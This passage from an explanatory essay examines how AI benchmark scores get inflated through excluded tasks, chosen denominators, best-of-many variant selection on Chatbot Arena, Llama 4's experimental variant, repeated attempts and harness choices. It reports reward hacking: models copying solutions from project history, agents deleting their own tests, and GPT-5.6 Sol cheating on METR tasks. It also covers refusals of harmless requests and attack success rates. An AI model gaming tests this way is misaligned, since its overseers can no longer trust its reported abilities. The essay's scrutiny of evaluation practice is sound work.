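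Epoch AI also estimated how much its own exclusions matter. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and only if a model passed every other task and failed all 16. Models on the benchmark's public leaderboard had already solved 11 of the 16 tasks at least once. For GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, excluding the tasks would have lowered its leaderboard score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The effect of OpenAI's exclusions is therefore probably much smaller than the worst case, although the two lists may contain different tasks and Epoch AI gives the comparison for only one model.

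OpenAI's explanations vary a little. The chart caption in the GPT-5 post for developers describes the 23 excluded tasks as ones whose solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", while the footnote keeps the April wording that they "could not run". An evaluator can still score a task whose correct solution passes only some of the time, though with more noise, but not one that won't run. The main launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), refers to "a fixed subset" of 477 tasks that the company had validated internally, which sounds more like a design choice than a technical fault. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic fixed the problems in later releases and used all 500 tasks, so the obstacles were not permanent.

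People tend to drop such notes when they reuse the number. In February 2026, OpenAI described progress on the benchmark as a rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. The first figure is GPT-5's score on 477 tasks. The second is Claude Opus 4.5's score on LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* leaderboard, and Anthropic presumably tested that model on all 500 tasks. On the full set, the apparent gain of 6 points could be anywhere from 4.8 to 9.4, depending on how many of the other 23 tasks GPT-5 would have solved.

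Leaving out 23 tasks could matter far more at today's scores. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent evaluator's results page, listed the top three models at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% on 1 September 2026. A model that scores 97% fails 15 of the 500 tasks, so excluding 23 could remove every failure and produce a perfect score. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum, and OpenAI dropped it after a later audit found faults in many tasks.

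### Questions that a system declines

Some denominators leave out cases by design. Suppose a system faces 100 questions, answers 40 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 50. Its accuracy is 40/50, or 80%, on the questions it attempted, and 40/100, or 40%, on all of them. A simple product connects the two:

accuracy on all questions = accuracy when attempting × share attempted = 80% × 50% = 40%

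Both figures are correct, but they serve different purposes. A doctor who has received an answer needs the 80% figure to judge how far to trust it. A company that wants to replace its help desk needs the 40% figure to estimate how many customers will get a correct answer. Someone worried about false information may care most about a third figure, the 10% of all questions that produced a wrong answer.

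The upper and lower bounds from the SWE-bench case do not apply here because no results are missing. The evaluator knows that the user got no answer to the 50 declined questions.

A developer can easily raise a system's accuracy on attempted questions by having it attempt fewer. If the system answers only the 20 of the 100 questions it finds easiest and gets 19 right, its accuracy rises to 95% on attempted questions but falls to 19% on all questions. That could be a real improvement in a field where a wrong answer is much worse than none. If users needed the other answers, it is behavioural gaming, because the evaluator has counted correctly and the score has risen while the system has become less useful. It would be measurement manipulation if the declared rule was accuracy on all questions and the developer quietly published the 80% accuracy on attempted questions instead.

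### Denominators in safety figures

Safety figures raise the same problem, and headlines often omit the denominator. A model's refusal rate should be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Its overall refusal rate is 47.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 13.5% on a test in which only a tenth of the requests are harmful. The overall rate mostly reflects the mix of requests the evaluator chose, so evaluators should report the rates for harmful and harmless requests separately.

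Relative changes omit the denominator. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* announced that the new model had reduced "unnecessary refusals by 45%" compared with its predecessor. A drop in refusals from 20% to 11% of harmless requests would be a 45% reduction, and so would a drop from 2% to 1.1%, but users would notice the first much more. The announcement does not give the starting rate or the kind of request, though it refers readers to a longer document for safety results.

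An attack success rate is the share of attempts to get around a model's safeguards that work. Suppose testers take 100 harmful requests and try ten different wordings of each, which makes 1,000 attempts. A filter blocks 800 of them before they reach the model, and 50 of the remaining 200 succeed. Those 50 successes cover 40 of the original requests. The developer could truthfully report any of these figures:

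| Denominator | Attack success rate | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 attempts | 5% | How often one such attempt gets through |
| The 200 attempts that reached the model | 25% | How the model copes with what the filter misses |
| The 100 harmful requests | 40% | How much a persistent attacker can obtain |

A company that reports a 5% attack success rate and a rival that reports 40% may have equally safe systems if the first counts the share of attempts that succeeded and the second counts the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. Testers can lower the first rate without making the system any safer by adding hundreds of weak attacks that fail. The second rate wouldn't change.

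On the day it launched GPT-5, OpenAI reported factual errors using two different denominators. The post for developers gives the share of individual claims that were wrong, which on one test of long factual answers was 1.0% for GPT-5 and 5.2% for o3. The main launch post counts whole responses, and reports that GPT-5's were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain an error on prompts typical of ChatGPT's users.

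Even when few claims are wrong, many answers can contain an error. If 2% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about a third of answers with 20 claims will contain at least one error. Padding can also lower the error rate per claim without removing any errors. An answer with two errors in 20 claims has an error rate of 10%, and adding 20 obvious truths halves it to 5%. Neither post gives reason to think that OpenAI's models padded their answers, but a reader who compares models on errors per claim should also look at answer length.

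### Moving cases between categories

An evaluator can also change a rate by moving cases from one category to another, without dropping any. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The developer reclassifies 20 of the easy tasks as hard, and the system had passed ten of those 20.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 80/100 = 80% | 30/100 = 30% | 110/200 = 55% |
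| After the move | 70/80 = 87.5% | 40/120 = 33.3% | 110/200 = 55% |

Both categories' pass rates rise, while the overall pass rate stays the same. The moved tasks had a pass rate of 50%, which is below the easy category's average of 80% and above the hard category's average of 30%. The same thing happens whenever the pass rate of the moved tasks lies between the two categories' averages. Statisticians call it the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American comedian who joked that migrants from Oklahoma to California had raised the average intelligence of both states.

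Moving a task to a different difficulty category may be reasonable, since developers do misjudge how hard tasks are. But the resulting change in scores shouldn't count as progress. Readers can check whether results improved by asking for the total across all categories, or for the old results under the new categories.

The total is a weaker safeguard when each category has its own standard of success, as with the English ambulance services that downgraded late calls. In the earlier example, moving seven late calls out of the top category raised its rate from 70/100 to 70/93. Suppose the category below has a limit of 19 minutes instead of eight, and all seven crews took ten minutes to arrive, which fails the first limit but meets the second. If the lower category had 180 successes out of 200, its rate rises from 90% to 187/207, or 90.3%. The total also rises, from 250 to 257 successes out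 of 300, because the seven failures now count as successes. An auditor would have to check how the calls were categorised to find out what happened.

Evaluators of AI models can do something similar if they have a category for runs that failed through no fault of the model, such as when a server crashed. Relabelling an ordinary failure as a technical one removes it from the denominator, just as an exclusion would.

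### Weights, sub-tests and limits

A composite index combines several scores into one, usually as a weighted average, and the weights can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 60 in mathematics, while model B scores 65 and 78. With equal weights, B leads by 71.5 to 70. If coding counts for 60% of the index, A leads by 72 to 70.2. Neither weighting is wrong in itself, but it is suspicious if a developer chooses the weights after seeing the scores.

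Replacing a sub-test can have a larger effect. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents, which are models equipped with tools for programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.5 model rose from 65 points to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with the Opus 4.8 model, at 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. The 11-point rise would fit an equally weighted average of three tests in which a score of 64 replaced the 31.

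The switch did not make Codex better at programming. Artificial Analysis had a good reason to switch, because some models had copied the correct solutions from the projects' recorded history instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) later estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken. The new index may well be more accurate than the old one, but a chart that joined the 65 to the 76 would show progress that did not happen.

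DeepSWE also changed how it counts test results in version 1.1. If an agent deletes some of the tests that judge its work, or makes them stop early, the scorer records the absent results as missing or failed. Otherwise an agent could pass a task by excluding tests it would have failed. *DeepSWE v1.1* reports that most scores moved by only a few points after this and other changes. GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67% at one setting and rose from 62% to 64% at another, and the top of the ranking stayed in the same order.

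Evaluators also limit how long a system may work, and changing that limit changes which attempts count as failures. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* discloses at the top of its results page that the operators of a benchmark for writing software tests raised the limit from 250 steps to 500 for newer models in July 2026. A newer model can now pass a task in 300 steps, while an older model would have been cut off at 250. Unless someone reruns the older models under the new limit, part of any gap between old and new models may come from the limit. The same update also blocked ways of looking up the solutions, which could lower scores, so readers can't easily correct for the higher limit.

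Epoch AI dealt with a similar break differently. When it upgraded its harness and raised its limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores improved significantly. Epoch gave the benchmark a new version number, retested key models, and removed the older results from its default chart.

The period of measurement matters in the same way for systems already in use. If a customer-service assistant resolves 70% of requests in each of the first three quarters of a year and 82% in the last, the developer can report 73% for the year (with equal numbers of requests each quarter) or 82% for the latest quarter. Someone deciding whether to buy the assistant now may reasonably prefer the latest figure. But if the developer reports the latest quarter when its result is good and the whole year when it is bad, the published series will overstate the assistant's performance even though each figure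 is correct.

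## How does choosing among runs, variants or settings inflate a score?

A developer who runs a benchmark many times, or tests many versions of a model, has many chances at a good score. Each result may be correct, but the published one will tend to be too high, because developers usually publish their best result, and the best result is usually partly due to luck.

### Selection on noise

Suppose a system has a 60% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. Its score averages 60% but varies from run to run, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 4.9 points. If the developer runs the benchmark five times and reports the best run, the reported score will average about 66%, although the system has not improved.

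More generally, suppose that N variants of a model are equally good, and that each variant's score contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score will exceed the true one by c × σ, where c depends only on N:

| Variants tested (N) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations (c) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

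Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants. With 27 variants, it reaches two standard deviations of the measurement error. If that standard deviation is 10 rating points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models will look about 20 points better than it is.

Developers also have a good reason to test several variants, which is that some of them may really be better. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings. The observed ratings then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the top variant's expected lead over the average is c times that. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the lead is real, and the rest is luck. For 27 variants and a measurement error of 10 points:

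| True spread between variants (τ) | Apparent lead of the best | Real gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

The real gain gives users a better model. The inflation shrinks as the variants differ more, because which one wins then depends more on quality. A developer can separate the real gain from the inflation by retesting the winner on fresh questions. On average, only the real gain remains in the new score.

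Errors in the variants' scores are rarely independent, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. Luck that all the variants share moves their scores together, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) asked how large a lead over a rival must be to show convincingly that at least one of a provider's variants is better. In their examples, 27 related variants needed the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely the variants' scores moved together.

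Outsiders can't observe that correlation, and even a developer could easily measure the wrong one. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 mathematics problems. When they pooled all the questions, the typical correlation between two variants was 0.90. But a leaderboard that averages the two test scores gives GSM8K half the weight, and its score is noisier because it has fewer questions. GSM8K contributed about 91% of the noise in the average, and the variants agreed much less on it, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46, which leaves more room for chance to inflate the best score. The figure rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, instead of its individual questions, as the random sample.

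Of 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks, only three had a lead large enough to count as statistical evidence, even assuming nobody had selected anything. Noise alone could therefore explain most of the gaps, and hidden selection matters mainly for the few clear leads. Nobody outside the company behind the top model knows how many hidden variants it tested. If every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, the model's lead would still count as evidence with about 17 variants, but not with 27.

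### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Yang and Chen took the number 27 from a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Researchers from Berkeley and other universities launched it in 2023 under the name LMSYS. Its operator later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

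A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model the rating that best explains all the votes together. On the usual chess scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A model with a 20-point rating lead wins about 53% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%, so it takes many votes to tell apart models with similar ratings. If a model faces evenly matched opponents and nobody votes for a tie, the error in its rating after n votes has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The highest-rated of 27 identical models would on average be rated 22 points too high after 1,000 votes each, and 13 points too high after 3,000.

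The Bradley–Terry model can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. It also assumes that the votes behind each rating are a representative sample, and a provider that keeps only its best-scoring variant violates this assumption.

### The 27 private variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million LMArena battles (paired comparisons), along with records of 243 models from 42 providers. LMArena had removed private models from its released data, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

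"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta had 27 private models on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. On the main leaderboard, Google had 10 private models and Amazon had 7, but academic laboratories had none.

The attribution to Meta relies on the models' answers, such as "Llama, trained by Meta", which are imperfect evidence. In the same data, routing systems that LMArena had built gave their name as ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta gave such answers in four responses or fewer, but the other 20 did so at least eight times each, so the count would still be high even if a few attributions were wrong. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the same number but refers to "one provider" instead of Meta.

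LMArena denied favouring any provider but did not dispute the count. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

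Singh and colleagues called the practice an unstated policy, while LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024. The LMSYS (2024) rules do limit the leaderboard to models that outsiders can use. But LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that earlier versions left this unclear and that a small laboratory could have been allowed to test 27 variants without knowing it.

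### How many points did selection add?

Singh and colleagues simulated votes for a family of variants with an average true rating of 1200, calculated each variant's rating and recorded the highest. With 20 variants, the highest rating rose by about 50 points. In another simulation, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its provider could choose among several variants, while the stronger family's provider submitted only one.

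LMArena objected to a larger figure, a gain of 100 points or more. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution without using the Bradley–Terry model, so the result depended entirely on the spread the researchers chose. The paper now describes simulated battles and a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, but a summary box still gives 100 points from 10. The researchers seem to have revised the simulation and overlooked the box.

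When LMArena simulated identical submissions, it found that scores were inflated by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since the rough formula above gives 14. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require observed ratings with a standard deviation of about 27 points, much more than voting error alone produces after a few thousand votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation therefore also included the real gain from finding a better variant, while LMArena's measured only the inflation. For variants with thousands of votes each, LMArena's figure is the better estimate of the inflation.

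LMArena was also right that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. But its reply doesn't settle whether the ranking was fair, because a provider that submits only one variant gets neither the inflated score nor the real improvement that can come from choosing among several.

Singh and colleagues showed on the live site that even a small inflation can change the ranking. They submitted the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

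LMArena pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, the scores of two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, so the observed gap of 17 is well within the normal range. But the overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider that picks the higher score benefits from this ordinary variation.

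LMArena also replied that providers couldn't simply report their highest score, because it published a score only for the model they released. This reply also missed the point because, as Willison pointed out, a provider could see all the scores before deciding which model to release.

Selecting the highest-scoring variant makes the measurement faulty, even though recounting the winner's votes would produce the same rating. The published margin of error is valid only if nobody chose the model for its high score, so an honest observer with the full record of all 27 variants would have to correct for the selection. It is harder to call this manipulation, because LMArena allowed it. It still harmed readers, who saw an inflated rating without the number of variants they needed to correct it.

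### Votes as training data

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI each took part in 34% of the sampled battles, against 3.3% for Reka, a start-up. These peaks exaggerate the usual difference and come from small samples. OpenAI's figure is based on 100 battles collected on 28 February 2025, when its GPT-4.5 was new. LMArena replied that it deliberately showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

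Extra votes make a rating more precise but do not raise it by themselves. The added precision reduces the inflation from selection. However, a provider whose model appears more often sees more of visitors' prompts and can use them to prepare its next model. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a provider testing an unreleased model also received samples of up to 20% of the votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received 29.7% between them.

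LMArena said the researchers put open models' share at only 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and counts open-weight models separately. The two categories total 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking if visitors' questions change over time, because a retired model's rating reflects only the old questions. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. When they retired one model at that point, the four ranked in a different order than when all of them stayed. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

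To test how useful the data was, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model on the same amount of material, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Chatbot Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site, using another AI model as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain reported in the paper's abstract. MMLU scores fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

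LMArena replied that ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena itself. Singh and colleagues defended the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. But that correlation is for models in general and could be weaker for models trained specifically on Arena prompts. LMArena is therefore right that the experiment does not establish the size of the gain on Chatbot Arena, though training on visitors' real questions very likely gives some advantage there.

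Training on Arena data differs from choosing among variants because it changes how the model behaves. If the model learns to please voters without becoming more useful, the result is behavioural gaming, and fresh votes won't remove the advantage. The MMLU scores are a reason to suspect this but don't prove it, since a model could become better at answering voters' questions without improving on a multiple-choice exam.

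### What Arena changed

In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes after release, but only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the broader rules in Arena (2026), any model that Arena tested before release has a preliminary score until enough fresh votes arrive, and providers can no longer stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

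Fresh votes reduce the inflation only gradually if Arena combines them with the old ones. Suppose a model enters with 3,000 votes and an inflation of 11 points. After 2,000 fresh votes, about 6.6 points of inflation remain, because three-fifths of the votes were cast before the model was chosen. A rating based only on the fresh votes would avoid this problem, but its margin of error would be larger at first.

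Arena has not adopted the main recommendation of Singh and colleagues, which was to publish every variant's score and limit how many a provider may test, with a suggested maximum of three at a time. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, providers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating settles. Readers therefore still can't tell how many variants a leading model was chosen from.

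### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the high Chatbot Arena ranking of a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. Users of the released model soon noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

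In *12 posts tagged “lm-arena”*, Willison quotes LMArena's response that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the released version to the leaderboard and said it would update its rules.

Meta's explanation is harder to establish. Particle News' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, an aggregator's summary, reports that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle blamed differences between cloud services for outsiders' failure to reproduce the company's results. Such differences can affect a score, but they would not explain the Arena ranking, because the model on the leaderboard was different from the one outsiders tested.

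In January 2026, the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats this as an admission of manipulation. LeCun's remarks are strong evidence from a senior insider, but he was leaving to start his own company after falling out with Meta's management over its direction, and the quoted remarks do not specify which model produced which score.

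A company can report better results than any one of its models achieves by using different models for different benchmarks. For example, one variant might score 80 in coding and 60 in conversation, while another scores 65 and 85. A table that lists 80 for coding and 85 for conversation would contain two accurate scores, but neither variant achieves both.

The Llama 4 case involves both forms of gaming. Choosing the best of many variants inflates the measurement, whether or not the rules allow it. Tuning a variant to please voters is behavioural gaming if its answers are no more useful, since the votes are real and Arena counted them correctly. Presenting that variant's rating as the released model's would be measurement manipulation, because an honest observer who tested the released model would get a different score. The "experimental" label makes this less serious, but a reader could easily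 miss what it meant.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

So far the developer has chosen among complete results. A scoring rule can also allow several attempts at each task. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and k = 5, this gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The same system can therefore produce very different scores on 100 tasks:

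| How the evaluator counts five attempts per task | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of the five runs | 30% |
| Best of the five complete runs | About 35% |
| At least one success on the task (pass@5) | 83% |
| Success on all five attempts | 0.2% |

The 83% applies only if every task has the same 30% chance. If the system always solves 30 of the tasks and never solves the other 70, its average and its pass@5 are both 30%. A large gap between the two figures means that the system solves many tasks on some attempts but fails them on others.

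Pass@5 is a sensible measure when someone can easily recognise a correct answer, as a programmer with reliable tests can. It is misleading for a patient who asks a medical question five times and can't tell which answer is right. The last row is the relevant one for someone who needs a system to work every time.

Majority voting is a way to choose an answer without knowing which one is correct. The system answers the same question many times and submits its most common answer. This removes random mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. Suppose the system gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time. With 64 attempts, the right answer will nearly always win. But if the system gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, that answer will nearly always win instead.

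A score from majority voting measures a real ability, since a user could run the same procedure, though voting over 64 attempts takes about 64 times as much computing. It becomes a problem when a chart compares that score with a rival's score from one attempt. OpenAI employees made this complaint about Grok 3, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in February 2025. TechCrunch reported that xAI had published a chart in which two Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics exam. The employees pointed out that the chart showed Grok's results with majority voting over 64 attempts but omitted the same result for o3-mini-high. On the first attempt, both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high.

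Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with one another. His reply may show that the practice was common, but it does not make xAI's comparison fair. Even if every figure in xAI's chart was correct, the ranking could still depend on giving one side 64 attempts and the other side one. Readers can see that difference if the chart labels the number of attempts, but to correct for it they also need the rival's score with 64 attempts.

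### Two scores on the same day

The choice of harness can affect a score as much as the number of attempts. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive, game-like environments whose rules the system has to discover. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's context management. Context management determines what information stays available to a model during a long task, for instance by summarising earlier moves when the full record no longer fits.

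The 62.7% score measures Astra under the same conditions as other companies' models, so it is the figure to use for a ranking. The 99.9% score measures what Astra can do with tools that OpenAI designed for it, which is more relevant to a customer who will use those tools. The 37.2-point gap comes from the harness. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness would be misleading, because the rival might also score higher with its own company's tools.

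The foundation avoided selective reporting by publishing both scores and naming the harness for each. Readers can choose the figure that fits their question and see how much the result depends on the harness. If OpenAI had tried both harnesses privately and only the 99.9% had appeared, without its conditions, the number would have been just as accurate, but readers could not have made a fair comparison.

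## When is it legitimate to exclude or rescore results?

Suppose an exam has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on five. A pupil who answers every question correctly scores 95%. Correcting the key raises the score to 100%, and nobody would call that manipulation. Evaluators of AI systems also have to deal with crashed servers, ambiguous questions and systems that break the rules of the test. If they leave the original score unchanged out of caution, they may give readers a less accurate result.

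A change can correct how the declared rule was applied, or it can replace the rule. If the rule gives a point for every correct answer, correcting an error in the answer key brings the reported score R closer to M, the score the rule gives when applied properly. If the examiner decides to award half marks for good working, the rule changes, and so does M. The new rule may well be better, but the difference between the old and new scores isn't evidence of progress.

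### What makes a change improper?

Correct repairs to an answer key can distort a comparison if they come from checking only one system's failures. Suppose that systems A and B each know 70 of the 100 answers. Because of errors in the key, each system loses five points it deserved and gains two it didn't, so both score 67. The errors affect different questions for each system. A's developer checks A's failures, finds the five errors that lost it points and gets them corrected, which raises A's score to 72. B still scores 67, even if it is rescored with the corrected key, because nobody looked for the errors that lost it points. A's score is now two points too high, and B's is three too low.

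Five questions help to identify a change of this kind:

1. Did the evaluator fix the rule before seeing the results? If so, the results can't have influenced it.
2. Did the evaluator apply the rule to every system? Otherwise the scores no longer measure the same thing.
3. Did the evaluator decide on the change without knowing who would gain? A's developer fails this test, because the search covered only the questions where a correction could help A.
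4. Did the evaluator disclose the change?
5. Did the evaluator publish both the old and the new figures? Readers can then see how much depends on the change, and reverse it if they disagree.

Honest evaluators will often fail the first test because nobody can foresee every fault in a benchmark, so the third then matters most. Someone who doesn't know which system gave which answer can decide whether questions are faulty, checking those that systems passed as well as those they failed. Where that is impractical, evaluators can ask whether they would have made the same change if it had moved the score the other way. Disclosure limits the damage from a bad change but doesn't justify it.

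### Patients who stop taking the drug

Medical researchers have long faced a version of this problem. In a trial, they randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo, and some patients then stop taking their pills. An "intention-to-treat" analysis compares all patients by assigned group, whether or not they took the treatment. A "per-protocol" analysis compares only the patients who followed the instructions.

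Leaving out patients who didn't take their assigned drug can badly mislead, even though a drug can't help someone who doesn't take it. The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial in men who had survived a heart attack, showed this in 1980. Of the men assigned to the drug clofibrate, about 15% of those who took at least four-fifths of their doses died within five years, against about 25% of those who took less. In the placebo group, the figures were about 15% and 28%. Taking a placebo regularly cannot have saved those lives, so the men who took their pills must have differed from the others in another way, perhaps by being healthier to begin with. Overall, about 20% of the clofibrate group and 21% of the placebo group died, which is no real difference.

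Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, and excluding patients for what they did afterwards can undo this. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of offering a drug, which will be smaller than the effect of taking it if many patients stop. In a trial meant to show that a new drug works as well as an old one, this can make two unequal drugs look alike, so researchers often report results both with and without the exclusions.

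### Three time horizons for one model

An AI model can also depart from the protocol by cheating. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had to decide how to treat such runs when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs. According to 4o4 AI, METR's test suite has about 230 tasks, and a model typically attempts each one eight times. METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail and fits a curve that shows how success declines as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%.

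METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness, and the treatment of those runs changed the result enormously:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
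| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

A toy set of 20 tasks shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model solves eight tasks honestly, cheats on six and fails six. Suppose also that half of the tasks are short and half long, and that five of the six cheats happen on long tasks:

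| Treatment of the six cheats | All 20 tasks | Ten short tasks | Ten long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 8/20 = 40% | 7/10 = 70% | 1/10 = 10% |
| Discard | 8/14 = 57% | 7/9 = 78% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Count as successes | 14/20 = 70% | 8/10 = 80% | 6/10 = 60% |

If cheats count as failures, the success rate falls from 70% on short tasks to 10% on long ones, so the 50% point lies between them. If cheats count as successes, the model passes 60% of the long tasks, so the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks in the set and the evaluator can only extrapolate. METR probably got its figure of over 270 hours this way, since The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

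Like any exclusion, discarding the cheating runs assumes that the model would have solved the missing tasks as often as the others, which in the toy set means about 3.4 of the six. A model that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have solved fewer, so discarding those runs overstates its score. Discarding also removes half of the long tasks, which show the limit of the model's ability. METR had the same problem, since without the cheating runs it had no data for several informative long tasks.

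Exclusions do much less harm when they are random. Epoch AI ran into frequent connection errors when it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI drew a random sample of 100 problems and retried each until it finished. The smaller sample widened the margin of error but gave the model no systematic advantage.

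### Was METR's rule proper?

METR's handling of GPT-5.6 Sol does well on all five tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* confirms that METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, and gentic.news reports a time horizon of about 5.7 hours for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, under the same rule, so METR did not invent the rule for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also published the results under the two alternatives.

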